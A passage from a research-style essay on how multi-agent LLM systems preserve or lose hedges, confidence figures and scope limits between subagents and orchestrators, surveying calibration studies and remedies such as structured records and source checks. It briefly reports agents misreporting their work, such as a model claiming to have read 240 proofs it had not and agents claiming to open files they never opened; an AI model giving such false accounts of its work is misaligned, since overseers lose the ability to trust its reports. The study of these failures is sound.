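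Estimates made partway through a task were no better at predicting success. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The estimates fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve, so an orchestrator would have learned almost nothing from this growing doubt.

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answered yes-or-no questions about 11 datasets on a scale from 0 to 100. They ran it 100 times on each dataset and 100 times on a shuffled copy, which contained no real relationships. A supervising agent read each analysis and guessed how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer. Its guesses correlated with the actual share at 0.34 on the original data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. Most guesses fell between 30 and 70, regardless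 of the analysis.

These correlations support the objection only indirectly. A supervisor made the estimates, rather than the agent that did the analysis, and it was estimating whether a conclusion would survive a rerun. An agent can reach the same wrong conclusion every time. The result does show that asking a second agent how confident to be is a weak substitute for rerunning the analysis.

Models may also be more confident in their own answers than in a user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models gave some wrong answers a confidence near zero when a user supplied them, but up to 60% when the same answers appeared as their own.

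### Overconfident estimates can still rank findings

Confidence estimates can all be too high and still be useful. Suppose a subagent attaches 95% confidence to claims that are right 80% of the time and 85% to claims that are right 50% of the time. Both figures are inflated, but an orchestrator that can't check every claim would still know to check the ones marked 85% first.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, found this pattern in some tasks. Agents based on five models reported their confidence at every step while they shopped in a simulated store, did household chores in a text-based world (ALFWorld) or used copies of real websites. Their confidence was too high throughout, but GPT-5.1's confidence at the last step still separated successful runs from failed ones in the store (AUROC 0.81 to 0.90, depending on the prompting method) and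 in ALFWorld (0.85 to 0.95). On the websites, its AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.73, so one method did worse than chance (0.5).

Some ways of combining confidence across steps can make an agent seem to know more than it does. When Matsnev took a geometric mean over all the steps, the score in ALFWorld was 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing the confidences with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94, because failed runs were longer and this kind of mean tends to fall as steps accumulate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in the same environment, the step an agent had reached helped predict the outcome, but its stated forecast did not.

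Confidence ranked runs well in Matsnev's store but badly in Kaddour and colleagues' programming tasks. A likely reason is that an agent told to put a mug on a desk can see whether the mug is there, while a programming agent can't see the hidden tests that decide whether its program works. A research subagent is usually in the programming agent's position, since nothing in its context confirms that it has read a trial correctly. The ranking argument is therefore sound in principle but may not help much with research reports.

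A confidence score can rank answers fairly well and still be a poor filter. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that methods of estimating a model's confidence on realistic factual questions usually reach an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85. In a simulation at 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that confidence expressed in words tends to do worse than signals computed from the model's word probabilities or repeated answers. But instead of discarding doubtful findings, an orchestrator can send another subagent to check them, and then a false alarm only uses some extra tokens.

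### What a lost hedge costs

The Brier score measures the cost of a wrong probability. For each claim, take the difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. Square the differences and average them:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better. If claims of some type are right with probability q and the subagent always states p, the expected score is

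q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) is the uncertainty that remains when the stated probability is correct, and (p − q)² is the penalty for stating a wrong one.

If a subagent's claims are right 70% of the time and it states 0.7 for each, its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, where lower is better. If the orchestrator drops the figure and the reader takes each claim as 99% certain, the expected score rises to 0.21 + 0.29², or about 0.29. That is worse than the 0.25 from stating 0.5 for every claim.

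The harm from dropping a stated doubt depends on what the reader does next. Suppose acting on a claim gains 1 if it is right and loses 4 if it is wrong, while doing nothing gains 0. If the claim has probability p of being right, the expected gain from acting is p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.8.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | What the reader expects from acting | Decision | Actual average result |
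| -: | -: | -: | :- | -: |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −1.50 | Refuse | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | −0.50 | Refuse | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | +0.95 | Act | −0.50 |

Suppose a reader gains 1 point by acting on a correct claim and loses 4 by acting on a wrong one. If a claim has a 0.7 chance of being correct and the summary keeps that hedge, the reader correctly declines to act. If the summary drops the hedge and the reader takes the chance to be 0.99, they act, expecting to gain almost 1 point each time. They actually lose 0.5 on average, because seven gains of 1 and three losses of 4 over ten such claims leave them 5 points down. If they lost only 1 point by acting on a wrong claim, acting would be right at both 0.7 and 0.99, so losing the hedge wouldn't change the decision.

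A subagent that attaches 70% to every claim gives the orchestrator no way to rank them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly points out that a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. But as the arithmetic shows, the reader in the table still needs the 70% in order to refuse. The objection is right that ten identical hedges are redundant, since one line at the top of the report ("expect about three in ten of these to be wrong") would do the same job, but it is wrong that deleting them all does little harm.

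Even an overconfident figure can be better than none. If an agent states 73% confidence in tasks that succeed 35% of the time, its expected Brier score is about 0.37, where lower is better. A reader who has no figure and assumes the same tasks are 99% certain to succeed scores about 0.64.

Weak hedges can also be useful, depending on how much an error matters. The percentages in Sadi and colleagues' study imply about 651 right answers and 518 wrong ones. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a reader who acts on every answer scores 133. A reader who skips the roughly 200 hedged answers scores 189, even though the AUROC is only 0.56. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, neither the hedged nor the unhedged answers are reliable enough to act on, so a reader who knew the error rates would act on none of them, whether hedged or not.

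Needless hedges also do harm. If a claim is right 90% of the time, acting on it is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average. If a subagent reports the claim as only 70% likely, the reader won't act on it and loses that 0.5.

### Errors in both directions

Current models make both mistakes. In *NIBench*, Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra 36 claims from three published studies of Alzheimer's disease, along with the raw tables from a large patient cohort. The agents had to choose participants and methods, run the analysis, and decide whether the data supported the claim, contradicted it or left it undetermined. Experts had set the reference answers after examining many versions of each analysis. Each model judged every claim three times, for a total of 108 judgments per model.

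| Judgment | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Matched the experts | 79 | 79 |
| Overly certain | 18 | 7 |
| Overly cautious | 11 | 22 |

Claude and GPT-6 Astra had the same accuracy, but Claude more often reached a verdict that the evidence didn't justify, while GPT-6 Astra more often withheld a verdict that the evidence did justify. Neither model ever called a supported claim contradicted or a contradicted claim supported. Their code reproduced every number they reported, so the errors came from how they interpreted the results.

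One claim was that people with two early signs of Alzheimer's in the brain progressed to dementia faster than people with neither. Six of 36 people with both signs had progressed, compared with two of about 340 with neither. The experts judged the claim supported, and Claude agreed in all three runs. GPT-6 Astra called it undetermined every time because so few people had progressed. In one of those runs, it estimated that the first group progressed 45 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9 to 229.5. The size of the difference was therefore very uncertain, but even the low end of the interval meant that the first group progressed much faster.

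Another claim linked the build-up of the protein tau to the speed of mental decline. In one run, Claude's interval for the link was −0.009 to 0.367, which includes zero, as the interval in the migraine trial did. Claude still called the claim supported, citing the 94% of its alternative analyses that were significant. Those analyses reused the same participants, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. When the experts repeated their analysis on randomly redrawn participants, only 68% of the repeats supported the claim. The reference answer was "undetermined", which GPT-6 Astra also gave.

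An orchestrator that received only the verdicts could not correct either mistake. If the reports also included the intervals, it could see that one excludes "no difference" by a wide margin and the other doesn't exclude zero. A general rule to trust or distrust hedges would be a poor substitute, because extra caution would tend to reduce Claude's errors but worsen GPT-6 Astra's. The test covers only two models and one cohort, its 108 judgments are three passes over the same 36 claims, and another group of experts might draw the line for "undetermined" elsewhere.

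### What to protect and what to cut

The interval is a fact about the data, as are the 24 adults and the six weeks in the migraine trial. A subagent can copy these, along with notes like "the company's own press release" and "read abstract only", without any insight into its own reliability. The evidence about poor calibration is therefore no reason to drop them.

It also doesn't justify dropping a hedge that the subagent found in its source. Researchers who had seen the data wrote the "may have reduced" in the migraine abstract, and a radiologist who had seen the image wrote the "possible" in an X-ray report. Their judgment can be wrong too, but its quality doesn't depend on how well a language model estimates its own uncertainty.

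When a subagent reports its own doubt, a stated reason is more useful than a number. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' programming tasks, a reviewing agent gave a patch for a library catalogue an 85% chance of success. A second reviewer, told to look for bugs, gave it 25% and explained that the patch requested a new data field but a later step would leave that field out of the output. The patch failed. Such estimates are so unreliable that an orchestrator can't do much with the difference between 85% and 25%, but it can open the file and check that later step.

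| Qualification | Example | Treatment |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Scope limit, interval or count | 24 adults, six weeks, −2.6 to 0.4 | Keep beside the claim |
| Source or verification status | Press release only, no second source | Keep beside the claim |
| Admitted gap | Two of five filings would not open | Keep, with the missing items named |
| Hedge from the source | "May have reduced" | Keep at the same strength |
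| Subagent's doubt with a reason | A later step leaves out the new field | Keep the reason |
| Subagent's doubt without a reason | "I think", "possibly" | Keep some hedge; the exact word matters less |
| Subagent's stated probability | 70% | Keep, but correct it if past results show a bias |
| Decorative doubt | "This is a complex and nuanced topic" | Cut |

One way to spot decorative doubt is to check whether the orchestrator could act on it. It can't act on "more research is needed," but it can look for a paper's full text if it is told that a subagent read only the abstract, and it can narrow a claim if it is told what sample the study used.

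Factual statements about the work can still be false, like Claude Sonnet 5's claim to have read all 240 proofs. But readers can check that claim against a log of opened files. They have no similar record for checking whether a "possibly" was justified.

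## What keeps qualifications attached to findings?

Developers can change the prompt, the model's settings or the contents of a report. They can also add a check after the report, or read signals from inside the model. The remedies later in this list generally require more resources.

### Instructions

A general request for accuracy can make a model more likely to overgeneralize findings. Peters and Chin-Yee compared a plain request for a summary with a prompt that included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". The odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.90 times as high with the accuracy prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). A prompt that encouraged the model to take a deep breath and work step by step had no significant effect overall.

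The table gives the number of generalized summaries for the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which were already generalized.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

DeepSeek's count nearly doubled with the accuracy prompt, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that models asked for accuracy write more detailed summaries, which contain more claims that could be too broad. The prompt also doesn't mention scope, so a model might treat "the drug reduces strokes" as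 accurate.

A similar request can have the opposite effect on another model. In Liao and colleagues' study of defensive writing, asking GPT-6 Astra for scientific accuracy made it soften many of the claims it rewrote.

A more specific instruction works better. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts one after another: preserve the meaning, don't add unsupported content, and don't change the certainty of the original. With all three, the share of scientific findings whose certainty changed, averaged over five models, fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news sentences.

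The instruction about certainty reduced overstatement more than understatement. With none of the three instructions, models made 26.7% of the paraphrased findings sound more certain. The first two instructions lowered that share to 24.6%, and adding the third, about certainty, lowered it to 19.4%. The share made to sound less certain fell much less, from about 24% to 21%.

As a result, increases and decreases were about equally common, but two in five paraphrases still differed from their source in certainty. If 20 of 100 sentences become firmer and 20 become weaker, the average certainty may be unchanged, but a reader who relies on one of those 40 is still misled. Belem and colleagues conclude that prompting of this kind rebalances errors more than it prevents them. Their base paraphrasing prompt discouraged copying phrases from the source, which probably worked against the new instructions.

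Peters and Chin-Yee propose that software could automatically add an instruction to report results in the past tense. They did not test this, and a summary written in the past tense could still omit the sample.

### Temperature

Developers who call a model from a program, through its API, can also change the temperature for free, but many chat interfaces don't offer the setting. At temperature 0, the least random setting, a model always picks the most probable word, a method called greedy decoding.

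Two studies disagree on whether lowering the temperature helps. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 400 summaries at temperature 0 and found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. If half of the summaries at 0.7 were generalized, about 19% would be at 0. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding, which is equivalent to temperature 0, raised certainty distortion by 9 to 20%, depending on the model, and that most of the additional changes were increases in certainty.

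The two studies measured different outcomes. A summary that keeps the source's past tense but replaces "suggested" with "showed" would count as faithful in one study and distorted in the other. Peters and Chin-Yee asked for summaries of whole abstracts, while Belem and colleagues tested mostly newer models on single sentences. The comparison setting was a temperature of 0.7 in the first study, and a temperature of 1 with the least likely words excluded in the second.

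The way temperature works suggests another explanation. A temperature of T raises the odds between two words to the power 1/T. Suppose that at T = 1 a model writes "reduced" 60% of the time and "reduces" 40% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. At T = 0.7 the odds are 1.5^(1/0.7), or about 1.8 to 1, so "reduced" appears 64% of the time. At T = 0 it always appears. A low temperature therefore favors the more likely word, whether or not it is the better choice. If the model is slightly more likely to write "shows" than "suggests", it will write "shows" every time at T = 0.

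Peters and Chin-Yee's scoring could also make randomness look worse, because one broad claim was enough to make a whole summary count as generalized. If a summary contains five claims and each has a 20% chance of slipping into the present tense, 67% of summaries will contain at least one slip (1 − 0.8⁵). Temperature 0 would remove those slips, because the present tense was the less likely choice each time. A single rewritten sentence has fewer chances to slip than a whole summary. Testing these explanations would require scoring the same outputs for both scope and certainty at several temperatures. Until then, a developer can't assume that temperature 0 will preserve qualifications.

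### Structured records

A subagent can return each claim as a record with labelled fields instead of prose. This takes more tokens than an instruction but needs no special access to the model.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested such records in chains of five agents. The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and all lacked enough evidence to be supported or refuted. Each agent had to turn the previous agent's output into "a concise verified summary" for the next one.

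Depending on the condition, the agents passed on either plain text or a record containing the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and its history in the chain. No agent received new evidence. Five small open-weight models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each ran a chain alone. A mixed chain used all five in a fixed order: Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite. The researchers ran every claim three times.

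The researchers used a classifier to estimate whether the original claim entailed the final one, and whether the final one entailed the original. The claims counted as equivalent if each entailed the other. The final claim had gained information if only it entailed the original, and lost information if only the original entailed it. The researchers chose the classifier's thresholds using 145 outputs whose labels a person had checked. The table gives the percentage of claims in each category after five agents.

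| Final claim | Same model, text | Same model, record | Mixed models, text | Mixed models, record |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Equivalent | 62.67 | 96.95 | 31.33 | 95.73 |
| Gained information | 14.67 | 0.49 | 28.93 | 0.67 |
| Lost information | 3.87 | 0.04 | 6.73 | 0.13 |
| Contradicts the original | 11.37 | 1.57 | 20.67 | 2.07 |
| Original claim lost | 7.43 | 0.95 | 12.33 | 1.40 |

Records made a large difference in both kinds of chain. They also kept out most invented details. By the end of the mixed chain, 59% of the separate statements in the plain text had no support in the original claim or the available evidence, compared with 3% in the records.

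In the same-model text chains, only 74.73% of claims were still equivalent after the first agent. Most of the damage therefore occurred at that step, as it did when Belem and colleagues had models repeatedly paraphrase scientific findings. In the mixed chain, the share was still 79.27% after Llama, then fell to 41.60% after Mistral. Mistral may be worse at the task, but it always came fourth, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from the effects of its position or of earlier agents' changes to the claims.

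The agents usually preserved the extra fields as well. In the same-model chains, 91.45% of the final outputs had all the required fields intact. In the mixed chain, Mistral preserved them in only 64.6% of its outputs, while Granite, which came next, preserved them in 99.93%. The researchers checked each agent's fields against what that agent had received, so Granite could pass by copying an altered status without repairing it.

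One reason not to expect gains this large in a research system is that the word "verified" in the prompt may have made plain text look worse than it normally would. An agent given only an unsupported claim and asked for a verified summary might correct the claim or add a plausible detail, while an agent with a record could see that the claim lacked support.

The records may also have worked mainly by encouraging copying. In the mixed chain, the first three agents returned claims whose average distance in meaning from the original was 0.000, so they were probably repeating the original almost word for word. Copying works well for relaying one sentence, but a subagent that must reduce 50,000 tokens to 1,500 cannot do it. Cao and Dou leave testing a record with only a claim field to future work, so the separate effect of the source, status and history fields is unknown.

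The study doesn't measure certainty directly. If "may cause" became "causes", the classifier should in principle label the new claim as adding information, but the results don't separate such changes from added facts. FEVER claims are also mostly plain statements with few hedges to lose. The experiment is therefore good evidence that records help small models relay claims and their support status, but weaker evidence that records help preserve hedges such as "may".

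If a report has room for only a few fields, supporting evidence should probably be one of them. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, removing it from the messages that subagents can send mid-task did the most harm. Writing and handling these messages took about 35% of the system's total spending on GAIA, a set of research tasks, and 9% on GAIA2. The system still cost 11% less than AOrchestra on GAIA and 40% less on GAIA2, because it spent less on the rest of the work. A richer report can therefore pay for itself if it prevents wasted work, although these savings also came from letting the orchestrator change a subagent's task and tools while the subagent worked.

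### Passing the original file

A record still contains only what the subagent chose to include. The subagent can instead save its evidence to a file and return the file's location, so every later agent can read the same text. Without such a file, according to lecture slides from UT Austin, the first summary would keep the evidence, measurements and conclusion but lose source links, qualifiers and open questions, and a summary of that summary would keep only the conclusion.

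The slides credit the approach to Anthropic's account of its research system. They are teaching material and contain no measurements of this loss. The closest measurement comes from Liu's experiment with chains of notes. When each writer could read the full record, the two stronger models recovered most of the loss on the worlds where they had lost the most.

Saving a file is easy, but reading it takes up the orchestrator's context. The orchestrator could open only the files behind the two or three findings its answer depends on, but it would have to identify those findings first, and an overconfident report gives it less reason to open the file.

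The file should contain the original passage, not just the subagent's notes. In the migraine example, the subagent kept the interval and the sample size in its notes but changed "may have reduced" to "reduced". An orchestrator that read only those notes would learn that the result was imprecise, but not that the researchers had hedged it.

The slides also recommend an acceptance test for each handoff. The subagent returns a short receipt that software can check, and the receiver can reject a receipt that lists no evidence before doing more work on the task. A partial result is acceptable if the status and open questions describe what remains. This kind of check can detect an empty field but can't verify that the information in a completed field is true.

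### Comparing each sentence with its source

An orchestrator's answer can also be checked before the user sees it. Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and giving the model feedback, or having the model write several versions and rejecting those that change the certainty. They did not test either method. Peters and Chin-Yee propose using their coding scheme to compare the scope of summaries with that of their sources, but to evaluate models rather than to correct each answer.

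Such a check could combine the two approaches. A model would match each sentence in the answer to a passage in the source and identify which one sounds more certain. It would then check whether the sentence omits the population studied, changes past tense to present, or adds a recommendation. If it found a problem, the orchestrator would rewrite the sentence and the check would run again.

The early version of Belem and colleagues' judge caught 91% of strengthened sentences and rated 9% of neutral rewordings as firmer, which gives a rough idea of how well this might work. If 20 of an answer's 100 sentences were too firm, a judge with those rates would catch about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 7 of the 80 faithful ones, so around 72% of its warnings would be right. It would probably do worse in practice, because real changes are often subtler than the constructed ones. It would also need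 200 comparisons, because it reads each pair in both orders.

Writing several versions helps only if their errors are independent. If a model inflates a sentence 30% of the time, the chance that three independent versions are all inflated is 0.3³, or 2.7%. But models probably make the same mistake every time on some sentences. If a model always turns "possibly explained by" into "caused by", three versions are no better than one.

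The check has to use the original source. The orchestrator's sentence about migraines looks only slightly too strong when compared with the subagent's report, because the subagent had already reported a possible effect as a demonstrated one. In Jeffries' experiments, too, verifiers who could see only the tool's incomplete output accepted nearly all of the false answers.

### Confidence scores from trained models

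*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a research agent built around a model trained to track how well its evidence supports its conclusions. One part of the agent plans the report's sections, another searches for evidence, and a third writes the report. The searching model alternates between thinking, searching and reading, and updates a confidence score as it goes. The score comes from an extra component inside the model. The developers trained that component together with the rest of the model, so another team can't get the same signal by changing a prompt.

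Normalized expected calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect. On a set of research questions, the lowest error was 0.34, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the next best of the models tested, at 0.36. The improvement is small, and the remaining error is still large.

One of the paper's examples shows how such a score can mislead. An agent researching the principles of the investor Duan Yongping had a confidence of 3 after its first search and 8 after opening a result. In the printed log, however, the opened page contains only the sentence that the search results had already displayed. Because the agent had gained no new evidence, an orchestrator that received the 8 without the log would have trusted the finding too much.

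The full system scored 34.13 for report quality on a benchmark where the best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, scored 48.92. The gap isn't good evidence that confidence scores make reports worse, because the full system used GPT-4o, an older model, for planning and writing. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored 30.74 on the same benchmark.

### Passing on hidden states

The most invasive remedy tested so far passes on part of the subagent's internal state. Before a model chooses each word, it represents text as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Shi and colleagues argue that these can carry doubt that a written answer loses.

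They tested this with Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, on questions that required combining several facts. The model had to write a search query, read the web results and answer. For each question, the researchers collected 20 answers and grouped them by meaning. They classed the model's certainty as high if most of the answers agreed and low if the answers were spread over many groups. They then tested how well a receiver could use different kinds of handoff to tell the two cases apart, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

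| Handoff | AUROC | Accuracy (%) |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3 |
| Answer and uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7 |
| Answer and written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2 |
| Answer and hidden-state signal | 0.874 | 89.3 |

The hidden-state signal worked best, but a sentence describing the subagent's doubt closed about 65% of the gap between the bare answer and the hidden state. It did much better than a single number, and any two models that can read English can use it.

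The accuracy column can make the weaker handoffs look better than they are. By one strict definition in the paper, the model was unsure about 79% of the questions. If the handoff test used the same definition, a receiver that labelled every answer unsure would be right 79% of the time, about as often as one with the written description. The AUROC is more informative because labelling every answer unsure would not produce a high score.

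The experiment measured how much of the sender's uncertainty the receiver could recover, not whether the sender's answers were right, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as sure. This comparison also did not test whether an orchestrator given the signal would write a more careful answer.

The approach works only if developers can access the model's internals, which company APIs usually don't expose. Shi and colleagues describe several ways to pass the signal on. A small classifier can turn it into a score, which is easy to use but discards most of the detail. A system can also convert the signal into a few artificial input tokens for the receiving model, or pass on the internal activations. People can't read these tokens or activations, so Shi and colleagues recommend adding a readable summary when someone needs to inspect the result.

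### A sample report

For most systems, a readable record with a link to the original text is more practical. The example below is such a record for the migraine finding. Several of its fields come from UT Austin's sample receipt, with others added for research claims.

| Field | Entry |
| :- | :- |
| Claim | In 24 adults with migraine, the supplement may have reduced migraine days over six weeks. |
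| Result | −1.1 days a month against placebo (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 0.4, so no effect is possible) |
| Evidence | Link to the trial, with the sentence containing "may have reduced" copied from the abstract |
| Read | Abstract only |
| Not checked | Full paper (paywalled) |
| Reason for doubt | One small trial with an imprecise result |
| Limit on use | Do not recommend the supplement on this evidence or call the effect established. |
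| File | Saved copy of the abstract and search notes |
| Status | Partial |

The claim includes its hedge and sample, so an orchestrator that copies only that line still gets both. The unread paper has a separate field because it is easy to leave out of a paragraph about results. The limit on use is written as an instruction because, in Sun and colleagues' handoffs, an explicit order to stop worked better than a description of the problem.

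A full record is roughly 100 words, or about 130 tokens. A 1,500-token report could hold eleven records, but thirty findings would need about 4,000 tokens. A subagent could write full records for the findings most likely to affect the answer and give each of the others one line that includes the sample and source.

Required fields could also turn an omission into a false statement, because a subagent that would otherwise have left a gap unmentioned might write "none" under "Not checked". Smyth and colleagues found that agents often claim to have read files they never opened. The software should therefore fill in the "Read" field from its own log wherever it can, and leave the subagent to explain what the missing material might change.

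Nobody appears to have tested this exact format. A fair test would give the same sources and token limit to subagents that write ordinary reports and to subagents that fill in the fields, then count how many qualifications from each group reach the orchestrator's final answer. It should also count needless caveats, since a field for doubt may encourage subagents to invent them.
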